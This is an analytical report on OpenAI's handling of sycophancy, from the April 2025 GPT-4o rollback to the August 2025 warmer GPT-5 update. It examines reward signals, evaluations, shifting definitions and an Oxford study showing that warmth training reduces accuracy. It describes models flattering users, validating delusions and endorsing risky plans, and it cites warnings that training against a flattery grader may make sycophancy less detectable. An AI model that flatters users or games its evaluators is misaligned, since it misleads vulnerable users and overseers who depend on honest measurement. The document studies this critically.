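# OpenAI's August 2025 update to make GPT-5 warmer

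## The April 2025 GPT-4o failure and what OpenAI promised to change

On 15 August 2025 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, gave its new model GPT-5 a warmer default personality, so it answered in a friendlier and more personal way. GPT-5 was eight days old. Many users missed the model it replaced, GPT-4o, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a benchmarking study of chatbots, records their complaints that GPT-5 had forgotten the rapport they had built. OpenAI said its internal tests of the warmer version showed no rise in sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. In late April, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o that was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. On 2 May it published an account of its mistakes and a list of things it would do differently. That list is the obvious standard for judging the August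 update, which also changed ChatGPT's default personality.

### How OpenAI updates a ChatGPT model

Much of what outsiders know about the process comes from OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and shipped five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year under the same name, so "GPT-4o" refers to a series of models.

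Each update starts from a base model that has already learned from bulk text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it answers prompts, OpenAI scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. These scores, called reward signals, reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

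The weight of each signal matters as much as its content. OpenAI has not published its formula, but the simplest version would be a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each r is the score from one signal, each w is that signal's weight, and training pushes up only the total, R. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.3, while a user-approval signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. With 70% of the weight on the main signal, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.71 to 0.48. If that share falls to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.62, even though the main signal's scores are the same.

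OpenAI checks a candidate model in several ways before release. It first runs offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of conversations and problems, from mathematics to personality. Expert testers then talk to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations test mostly for harm that a malicious user could do with the model, but also cover its answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The last check is an A/B test, in which OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of real users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use with those of other users.

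In April 2025, only safety evaluations could formally block a launch. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods) and deception, but used those tests more to track overall progress than to block launches. A release could go ahead even if people were worried about the model's personality.

### What went wrong in April

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

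OpenAI gave the most detail about a new reward signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, employees told the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) more bluntly that the company had given too much weight in training to the exchanges that users liked.

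Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, inferred in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI had trained a reward model, a second network that supplies scores, to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Standard reward models learn from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, but this one would have had to learn from single ratings. Lambert thought it had probably been too easy to exploit, because reinforcement learning tends to increase whichever reward is easiest to raise. He also passed on a suggestion from the researcher John Schulman that sycophancy probably appears when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as ChatGPT users do when they rate a response. OpenAI confirmed little beyond the use of thumbs data and the weakening of its primary reward signal, so the reward model remains Lambert's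 inference.

There is less evidence that memory contributed. ChatGPT can carry information about a user from one conversation into the next, and OpenAI had seen cases where this made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert pointed out that memory's effect is hard to test because a fixed set of conversations would need a range of invented users, each with their own history.

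Hill and Valentino-DeVries, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that the company narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful and tested those with some users. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. By that spring, the rate of return had become an important measure for the ChatGPT product team. The offline evaluations also generally looked good.

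OpenAI's post-mortem says that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal test reports. But if the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a more specific concern than its post-mortem describes.

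OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that models should not be sycophantic, and it was researching mirroring and emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on a chatbot). But it had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so it had no measurements to support the testers' concerns. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such an evaluation in 2022. OpenAI favored the favorable metrics over the subjective doubts of a few experts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

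The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for earning. A model that flatters people will do well on a test that measures whether they like its responses. OpenAI conceded part of this when it wrote that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show the problem.

### Four days in public

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for that Friday mention "subtle changes" to GPT-4o's responses, which were meant to make it more proactive and better at guiding conversations. But users posted examples of GPT-4o praising a business selling literal "shit on a stick" and congratulating a person who reported having stopped their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary of the affair for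 policymakers, collects these examples.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any conversation starts. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. A hacker extracted the old and new prompts, and the developer Simon Willison compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). The old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". The new one replaced it with instructions to "engage warmly yet honestly" and avoid ungrounded flattery. OpenAI then confirmed that the "vibe" line was not the cause of the problem, though it had looked like it for a day or so, and that the new prompt was a stopgap until the old model was back. The new wording is relevant to the August update because even in an emergency OpenAI was trying to keep the warmth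 and remove only the flattery.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rollback returned users to a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, and GG was one of them. Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. At the end of April, the default model was therefore still sycophantic, though less so than the version OpenAI had withdrawn.

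### What OpenAI said sycophancy was, and what it promised

OpenAI first explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April. It described the withdrawn update as "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its post-mortem of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the model had aimed to please "not just as flattery", but also by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". It linked this behaviour to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky conduct.

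The difference between the two descriptions affects testing. A user might be sure that a colleague is plotting against them, and a model might soberly agree and suggest confronting the colleague that night. A test for excessive praise would pass this answer because it contains no compliment, although it is sycophantic by the 2 May description. Any later claim that sycophancy has not increased therefore depends on which description the test covers.

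The post-mortem also set out what OpenAI would change:

1. Behaviour problems can block a launch. The safety review will formally treat personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to stop a release.
2. Qualitative warnings count even when the metrics look good. OpenAI commits to blocking launches on the strength of proxy measurements or expert impressions, and to giving spot checks more say in the final decision.
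3. Tests for sycophancy become part of the deployment process.
4. In some cases an opt-in "alpha" phase will let interested users try a model and give direct feedback before launch.
5. OpenAI will improve its offline evaluations and its A/B tests, including its tests of whether models follow the Model Spec.
6. OpenAI will announce updates to ChatGPT's models even when they are "subtle", and will explain their known limitations.

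These commitments differ in how firmly they bind OpenAI. The fourth applies only "in some cases", and the fifth has no measure of success. The first two are strong, but they concern internal decisions that outsiders can rarely observe. The sixth is the easiest to check, since anyone can read the release notes, and it departed from OpenAI's usual practice. In August 2024, OpenAI had announced a GPT-4o update under the joke heading "Bug fixes and performance improvements". It said it would like to tell users exactly how the answers differed, but that how to measure and communicate such changes was still a research problem.

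OpenAI also made commitments outside the list. On 29 April it said that it would revise how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and that users would be able to choose from multiple default personalities. In the post-mortem it added that many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus, and that such use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

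### What outsiders made of it

People who had found the first explanation thin were much happier with the second. Willison (2025) compared it to a good report on a service outage, and thought "the biggest miss" was giving automated tests and A/B results more weight than the vibe checks. Lambert expected it to become a standard reference on how leading laboratories decide to release a model. He also had some sympathy for the decision to release the update, because by his estimate OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals, nearly all of them positive, and researchers are trained and inclined to trust what they can measure.

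Lambert rejected the suspicion, common among people he respected, that OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose to keep users coming back. Staff who train model behaviour had told him that retention "isn't remotely on their radar". That may well be true of the trainers, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported six months later that daily return rates were among the results that favoured HH. If the people choosing between candidates looked at those rates, which flattery raises, they could have favoured a flattering model without wanting one.

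In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the new blocking power and was astonished that OpenAI had lacked it. But he argued that the company had fixed only one problem, since it would now test for sycophancy but would again have no test for the next unforeseen fault. He wanted a test for everything in the Model Spec and something close to a veto for the expert testers. He also noted that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward, and quoted Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. This seems the most serious gap in the list, because all six promises concern catching or announcing a bad model rather than removing the pressure that produced one.

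Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, doubted that a sycophancy test would have been enough. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he agreed that the company should have had such tests, and then asked what they would have shown. He had already told Fortune's Sharon Goldman that training a model against sycophancy might only teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious" (*OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, 2025). Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford group on trustworthy AI, told Goldman that a full remedy would need substantial changes to how developers build and train models. If Adler is right, a good score on promise 3 could mean that the model is less sycophantic or that its sycophancy is harder to detect.

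By the summer, OpenAI had still given outsiders little information to tell these apart. Georgetown Law's brief, written by four former technologists at US federal agencies, came out on 30 July, eight days before the launch of GPT-5. It notes that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes, without technical details, and had not arranged independent verification. The brief also links the failure to departures from OpenAI's safety teams and shorter safety testing, but nothing in the post-mortem makes that connection, and OpenAI had never included the test that would have helped in its launch process. The brief raises questions about who approved the April update, how it scored on OpenAI's internal measures, what score a model needed for release, and what testing confirmed that the corrections worked. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that a coalition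 of 42 state attorneys general later sought the same sort of evidence, serving OpenAI on 12 June 2026 with a subpoena that demanded, among much else, its records on model sycophancy.

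## From the GPT-5 launch to the warmer personality, 7 to 15 August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The same day, it published the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests that included results from a test for sycophancy. OpenAI had no such test in April. Eight days after the launch, OpenAI relied on the same sycophancy testing when it said that a warmer GPT-5 was no more sycophantic than the original.

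### Training GPT-5 against sycophancy

In April OpenAI had reverted to an older version of GPT-4o and rewritten its system prompt. System prompts are easy to change, but OpenAI notes that they affect a model's answers less than post-training does, so for GPT-5 it addressed sycophancy in post-training. It scored the model's answers for sycophancy on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, and used the score as a reward signal. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI's launch announcement, adds that the company used examples that would normally lead to over-agreement to train the model not to respond that way.

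The new signal adds a term against flattery to a weighted sum of reward signals, so an answer that wins approval through flattery also loses points for it. This follows through on OpenAI's promise of 29 April to refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. The six promises of 2 May did not cover training. The signal's effect depended on its weight and on whether thumbs-up ratings were still among the rewards, but OpenAI's description of the training covers neither.

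OpenAI then measured the result offline, using messages that resemble real traffic and could prompt a bad answer, and online, using a random sample of answers from early A/B tests. In the table, gpt-5-main is the fast default model, which ChatGPT users know as GPT-5 Instant, and gpt-5-thinking is the slower model that reasons before answering.

| Model | Test | Result (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
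| GPT-4o, latest version | Offline | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main | Offline | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking | Offline | 0.040 |
| gpt-5-main, free users | Online, change from GPT-4o | −69% |
| gpt-5-main, paying users | Online, change from GPT-4o | −75% |

The card's text swaps the first two scores, but the launch announcement confirms the table's order. OpenAI reports there that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%, which suggests that the score is the share of replies that the test counted as sycophantic. OpenAI chose the prompts to provoke such replies, so 5.2% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary conversations.

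The online figures are closer to ordinary use, but they show only relative changes. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so a fall of 75% could be from 4% of answers to 1%, or from 0.4% to 0.1%. It called the online figures preliminary and gave no sample size for either kind of test.

The choice of baseline also makes GPT-5 look slightly better. OpenAI's model release notes list only one change to GPT-4o between the April rollback and the GPT-5 launch, a fix for image generation. The "latest" GPT-4o was therefore probably close to the version restored in April, which employees later described as sycophantic too. The 64% drop is a real improvement, but from a high starting level.

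Emotional reliance was a separate problem, and OpenAI had no benchmark for it that was ready to share. OpenAI wrote in the card that such reliance is hard to measure, partly because it seems to be rare, and that the company was asking clinicians and human-computer interaction researchers for feedback on its definitions and methods.

In the launch announcement, OpenAI also made the seemingly prescient admission that reducing sycophancy can sometimes reduce user satisfaction. It thought that other improvements had made up for this.

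### A week of complaints and concessions

OpenAI expected GPT-5 to feel like "a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence". On 7 August it made the model the default for signed-in users and withdrew GPT-4o and four other models without warning.

Reddit filled with complaints almost at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* distinguishes people whose working routines had broken from people who felt bereft. One user wrote, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, and that its warmth and understanding "felt... human". Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* cites a user of the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu who observed that many people's emotional needs had become too intense for any living person to bear. Switching to a competitor was little help to these users. The Decoder describes a study of their reactions in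 which one said of an AI companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Many others just disliked the tone. *OpenAI says it is updating ChatGPT's personality as users rage* (Griffin, 2025) reports complaints on Reddit and other forums that GPT-5 was not friendly or "warm" enough, and Fortune (2025) describes users who found it "colder, harsher".

Some of the anger was about problems unrelated to GPT-5's personality. ChatGPT now used a router to decide whether the fast model or the reasoning model should answer a question, and the router was broken for part of launch day. Sam Altman said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025) lists other grievances, including shorter answers, slower responses and fewer prompts, even for Plus subscribers. Some users suspected that OpenAI was saving money. A curt answer on 7 August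 might have been due to the broken router, the new personality or both, so the first day's complaints are poor evidence of how many people disliked the personality itself.

On 8 August, Altman wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and would get double the usage limits for GPT-5. He said OpenAI would watch how much people used GPT-4o before deciding how long to keep it. Access returned on 9 August, according to Heidelberg University. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman's admission that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people. In another post, he called people's attachment to particular models "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies, and said that removing the old models so suddenly had been a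 mistake.

Platformer points out that users were demanding GPT-4o's warmth back while newspapers were reporting on ChatGPT's part in some users' delusions. OpenAI had to respond to both groups with the same product. The Wall Street Journal had analysed 96,000 chats posted online and found dozens in which ChatGPT made delusional claims to people who seemed to believe them. The New York Times had reviewed 300 hours of one man's conversation with ChatGPT, during which he briefly became convinced he had found a mathematical formula that could take down the internet.

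On Tuesday 12 August, OpenAI made GPT-4o available by default in the model menu for all paying users, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Subscribers had previously needed to switch on a setting to see it, according to VentureBeat. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again. To address the complaints about the router, OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes, and it allowed Plus subscribers 3,000 messages a week in "Thinking" mode.

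Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge on Tuesday 12 August that dropping GPT-4o had been "a miss" and that OpenAI was working to bring that model's warmth to GPT-5 (The Verge's *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*). That evening Altman announced an update to GPT-5's personality that should feel warmer than the current one but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". He added that the real lesson was that OpenAI needed to let each user customise more.

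People on the free plan had the most to gain from such an update, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users. Free users could choose one of four optional personalities released with GPT-5, including a "warm and laid-back" one called Listener, but those who didn't choose one got the default.

OpenAI released the update before formally announcing it. On Thursday 14 August, Altman, Turley and other executives had dinner with about ten reporters in San Francisco. The update went out about an hour before the dinner began, according to an excerpt from The Verge in OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*. Two days earlier, Altman had described it as work in progress. Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman, over bread rolls, explores life after GPT-5*, reports that Turley said the new version would be warmer but not sycophantic, and would not reinforce negative behaviour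 in users. Turley liked how "to the point" GPT-5 was, but many people missed a ChatGPT that "would actually check in with you". He also said OpenAI had worked with mental health experts on a rubric for judging whether GPT-5 pushed back on unhealthy behaviour.

Altman told the reporters that "a very small percentage" of users were in parasocial relationships with a model, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. Zeff reports that Altman put the share of users with unhealthy relationships at under 1%. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so that could still mean several million people.

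### The announcement of 15 August

OpenAI wrote in its release notes for Friday 15 August, under the heading "GPT-5 Updates", that it was making GPT-5's default personality "warmer and more familiar" because users had found the first version "too reserved and professional". It wrote that the differences should feel subtle but make ChatGPT noticeably more approachable.

OpenAI then defined warmth as "small acknowledgements that make interactions feel more personable", such as "Good question", "Great start", or a brief recognition of the user's circumstances where relevant. It defined sycophancy as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere".

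That is a narrower definition of sycophancy than OpenAI's earlier ones. In April the company had written "overly flattering or agreeable", and its post-mortem of 2 May also included validating doubts and fuelling anger. The GPT-5 launch announcement, eight days before this note, used "excessively flattering or agreeable". The 15 August definition left out agreement, so soberly confirming a user's groundless suspicions would not count. Turley's remark at dinner the night before, about not reinforcing negative behaviour, was closer to the May description, which suggests that people at OpenAI still had the wider problem in mind.

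The tests may also have covered more than the definition did. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on examples that invite over-agreement, so its evaluations probably measured agreement at least to some extent. Outsiders could not check, because the sycophancy section of the system card gives no definition or sample conversation.

OpenAI's central claim, in the third paragraph of the note, is that the update "does not show an increase in sycophancy" compared with GPT-5's previous personality on the internal evaluations it had described in the system card.

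So OpenAI is comparing the warmer GPT-5 with the GPT-5 of 7 August, not with GPT-4o. This is to OpenAI's credit, because GPT-4o would have been a much easier standard. GPT-4o scored 0.145 offline, so OpenAI could have called a new personality that scored 0.10 a clear improvement, even though it would have been nearly twice as sycophantic as the original GPT-5. If the note's claim is right, the offline score stayed at about 0.052 or fell.

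How close to 0.052 is harder to tell, since "does not show an increase" can mean that there was none or that the test was too small to find it. Suppose the score is a share of replies, and that OpenAI tested each personality on 1,000 conversations (an invented number). The standard error of each measured rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.052 × 0.948/1,000) ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 percentage points. For the difference between two such rates it is about one point, and a rise of less than roughly two points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Sycophantic replies could then go from 5.2% to 7%, a third more than before, without showing up as an increase. With 10,000 conversations the margin shrinks to about 0.6 points. Using the same conversations for both versions would probably help too. OpenAI may well have had a large enough test, but the note doesn't include the number that would settle it.

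It is also unclear whether the "same internal evals" included the online measurement. OpenAI would have had to show the warmer version to some users first and sample its answers, in a week when the company was in a hurry. If it ran only the offline test, it released the update without knowing how often the new personality was sycophantic in real conversations.

### What OpenAI left out

The note contains no scores, sample sizes or explanation of how OpenAI made the model warmer. The speed of the change is consistent with a new system prompt, but OpenAI could also have started another round of post-training soon after the launch. The difference matters because, according to OpenAI's system card, post-training has the larger effect on a model's answers. OpenAI does sometimes disclose this information. When it adjusted the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026, it put "System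 Prompt Update" in the heading.

The note also has no list of known limitations, although OpenAI had promised in May to explain them even for subtle updates. OpenAI had disclosed limitations in its 7 June entry on ChatGPT's voice mode, warning of occasional drops in audio quality and stray sounds resembling advertisements or background music. The nearest equivalent in the 15 August note is a general remark that teaching models to be warm without being sycophantic is "an ongoing research challenge". The note doesn't mention an opt-in alpha phase either, though OpenAI had promised those only "in some cases".

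OpenAI's other channels did not supply the missing details. Its post on X, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, is a shorter version of the announcement. In it, OpenAI calls the new phrases "small, genuine touches" and repeats that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, again without giving a figure. The system card dates from 7 August, so its scores are for the original personality. OpenAI's separate page of model release notes, as it stood in June 2026, listed an update to GPT-5 Instant from 3 October 2025 but had no entry for 15 August.

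Altman wrote that most users should like GPT-5 better soon, but that "the real solution" was still to let them customise ChatGPT's style much more (quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5 To Make It Warmer And Friendlier*). OpenAI would then not have to find one style that suits 700 million people, but it would have more personalities to test. When it launched the first four optional personalities on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that all of them met or exceeded its internal "bar" for reducing sycophancy, but it did not specify the standard.

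## How outsiders judged the update, and whether warmth can be kept apart from sycophancy

OpenAI published no scores for the warmer GPT-5, so outsiders argued mostly about the two phrases it had given as examples, "Good question" and "Great start".

### Whether "Good question" is flattery

Tangermann, in the Futurism article *OpenAI Announces That It’s Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*, pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how praising a user's input differs from sycophancy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter for the following week, *AI #130: Talking Past the Sale*, wrote that such praise is sycophancy, "Period." He concluded that OpenAI's tests did not work, because their results had not changed even though OpenAI had deliberately made the model give more of this praise.

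That follows only if "Good question" is sycophantic. OpenAI counted it as warmth, and on that view the score should stay flat if the test works. Whether the phrase is sycophantic depends largely on how often the model uses it, which OpenAI didn't report. A user learns something from hearing it after one question in twenty, but not from hearing it after every question.

Mowshowitz conceded to Gyphonboy, a commenter who had defended the phrases, that people expect some sycophancy from each other and call it being sociable. He also passed on a counterargument from Colin Fraser, who distinguishes superficial sycophancy (telling users they are geniuses) from deep sycophancy (going along with whatever they propose). If only the deep kind does serious harm, the August phrases hardly matter. Mowshowitz agreed that the deep kind is worse, but thought praise contributes a great deal to chatbot-fuelled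 delusions.

A Hacker News comment reprinted in Search Engine Journal suggests how mild praise might affect a user. The commenter spent a weekend discussing physics with ChatGPT, when they thought it was at its most sycophantic, and began to wonder whether they had invented something. ChatGPT kept telling them it was "genuinely interesting stuff". They emailed a friend about it, and eventually their wife had them log off and go for a walk. The praise they quote is only slightly stronger than "Good question". But ChatGPT also seems to have agreed with their physics, so the story doesn't show how much of the effect came from the praise and how much from the agreement.

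Mowshowitz also thinks that everything in a language model is correlated, so a developer who trains for superficial sycophancy will get the deep kind too. Researchers can test this claim, and he called for papers on it. If OpenAI believed otherwise, he wanted to see its autoencoders, which are tools that pick out the concepts a model represents internally.

### Who wanted the change

Some users had liked GPT-5's original plain tone. Tom's Guide quotes Mark Valorian, who wanted ChatGPT to dispense information "parsimoniously" and asked OpenAI not to make "the silent majority" suffer for a vocal minority. Another user, Gosucoder, complained that the change favoured people who form attachments to AI over people who use it as a tool. Neither could know what the majority wanted, because replies on X are a poor sample of 700 million users, as were the Reddit complaints that led to the update.

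One developer had a more practical worry. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, they wrote that they were about to release a product built on GPT-5 and feared the model would change again. Its "clinical" manner had been "really transformative" for their work, but now "Great question!" was appearing in answers where it hadn't before. The developer said they weren't using the version that OpenAI keeps in step with ChatGPT, and that this might be a one-off. Mowshowitz noticed something similar in GPT-5 Pro just after the announcement and also said it might be a coincidence. These two anecdotes are weak evidence that the change reached beyond ChatGPT's default model.

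Altman's promise of more customisation was also an answer to people who disliked the new style. Platformer had similarly argued a few days earlier that AI companies should give users control and, where they can't, transparency. But customisation only helps if the model follows users' instructions, and Mowshowitz wrote that his own instructions to chatbots clearly weren't stopping them from saying "good question".

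The harshest critics accused OpenAI of giving in. Tangermann wrote that critics saw the update as self-interested, since keeping people hooked is good for business. He quoted the writer Jasmine Sun, who said that "humans want self-destructive things" and that companies like OpenAI have strong incentives to supply them. Mowshowitz compared OpenAI to a game-show contestant who turns a dial marked "sycophancy" back and forth while watching the audience. He blamed both users and the company for the pressure, but thought OpenAI also lacked the skill to produce the pleasant behaviour without the toxic kind.

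Altman had partly replied on 10 August, writing that OpenAI did not want its AI to reinforce delusions in a user "in a mentally fragile state". He was stating an intention, which did not change the commercial incentive.

If OpenAI was trying to win back its most attached users, the update did not work very well. Tangermann quotes one who found GPT-4o's emotional depth "fundamentally different from the surface-level 'kindness'" of the new GPT-5, which they called "kindness as a label". The update better suited people who had merely found GPT-5 stiff, and they had less reason to post about it because they were getting what they had asked for.

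### Two definitions and a bad business plan

OpenAI's August definition of sycophancy covered only excessive flattery, while its May description also took in urging impulsive actions. An example shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose a user with $40,000 in savings wants to quit their job and open a café. By their own figures it will cost $9,000 a month and take in $6,000, so the savings will last about 13 months. ChatGPT could answer in any of these ways:

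| Reply | August 2025 definition | May 2025 description |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and candid: "You've clearly worked hard on this. But it loses $3,000 a month, so please keep your job for now." | Not sycophantic | Not sycophantic |
| Flattering but candid: "What a brilliant plan, you're a born entrepreneur! But it loses $3,000 a month, so keep your job for now." | Sycophantic | Sycophantic |
| Plain endorsement: "The plan is sound. Hand in your notice and sign the lease." | Not sycophantic | Sycophantic |

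The flattering reply is silly, but a user who reads it to the end keeps their job. A user who follows the plain endorsement could lose their savings, and only the May description covers that kind of reply. A test based strictly on the August definition would record an improvement if an update replaced flattering answers with plain endorsements.

Readers of the announcement could easily assume that OpenAI had tested only for flattery. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that internal tests showed no increase in "flattery". OpenAI wrote "sycophancy", but the paraphrase was fair given OpenAI's definition.

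Some researchers define sycophancy more broadly than OpenAI did, even in May. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) uses a benchmark called ELEPHANT, which measures validation of the user's emotions and perspectives, indirectness in place of clear guidance, and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing. The plain endorsement would count as sycophantic for accepting the user's framing. The warm and candid reply might also count as sycophantic, for validation, because it opens by affirming the user's effort. OpenAI's "small acknowledgements" could therefore raise a model's sycophancy score on this benchmark without making its advice worse.

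A single sycophancy score can mislead in the other direction too. *PARROT* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark, Syco-bench, with separate tests for picking sides, mirroring the user, attribution bias and accepting delusions. The correlations between the tests were below 0.3, so results on one account for less than 9% of the variation in results on another. A model that does well on the mirroring test may still accept delusions. This is some evidence against Mowshowitz's claim that every kind of sycophancy comes together, but his claim was about what happens during training, and Syco-bench compares finished models.

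### One score for training and testing

Before the August update, Mowshowitz reviewed the launch system card and objected to how OpenAI trained GPT-5 against sycophancy. He argued that if a developer penalises obvious sycophancy but still rewards answers that please people, the model may learn to please them less obviously. He considered the approach a large improvement in the short term but expected it to fail in the long term. Adler had given a similar warning in the spring. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, also written before the update, Mowshowitz judged that the fast GPT-5 model's sycophancy had changed for the better but "still isn't great".

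Suppose that 150 of a model's 1,000 replies are sycophantic. Of these, 100 flatter the user and 50 wrongly agree without praise. The program that grades the replies detects only flattery. If training against this grader cuts the flattering replies from 100 to 36, the measured rate of sycophancy falls by 64%, as GPT-5's offline score did, but the true total falls from 150 to 86, or only 43%. If a warmer personality then adds 20 replies that wrongly agree without praise, the measured rate won't change.

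OpenAI has not said whether it used the same grader to train GPT-5 and to test it. If it did, testing on new conversations would not solve the problem, because the flaw is in the grader. A second grader not used in training would help, and so would experiments by people outside OpenAI.

### The Oxford experiment

The largest such experiment on warmth comes from the Oxford Internet Institute. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher) appeared in its peer-reviewed version in Nature in April 2026. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. To check that the models had become warmer, they measured how much more likely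 each answer was after words like "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new answers warmer.

The researchers tested each model before and after warmth training on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They also added remarks to the questions, such as ones in which the user seemed sad or stated a wrong answer as their own belief. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the plain questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The simple average increase is 6.8 points, and the estimated increase is 7.43 points in a regression that controls for task and model.

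| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives a rise of "+10 to +30 percentage points", which is much larger than these averages and can only describe particular models in the harder conditions. The study's charts, which average over the four tasks, show Qwen-32b losing more than 20 points in its worst conditions, while GPT-4o's losses stay in single digits. The university's press release, by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), adds to the confusion by describing warm models as "up to 30% less accurate". For example, a fall from 90% to 60% correct is 30 percentage points, but makes a model 33% less accurate. The release's other figure, that warm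 models are 40% more likely to validate false beliefs, is a relative increase, and would fit a rise of 11 percentage points from a starting rate of about 27%.

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. Warm models gave shorter answers, and shorter answers contain slightly more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.43 points to 6.99. The warm models still refused harmful requests as often as before and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. As the most important control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, and were consistently lower than those of the warm models.

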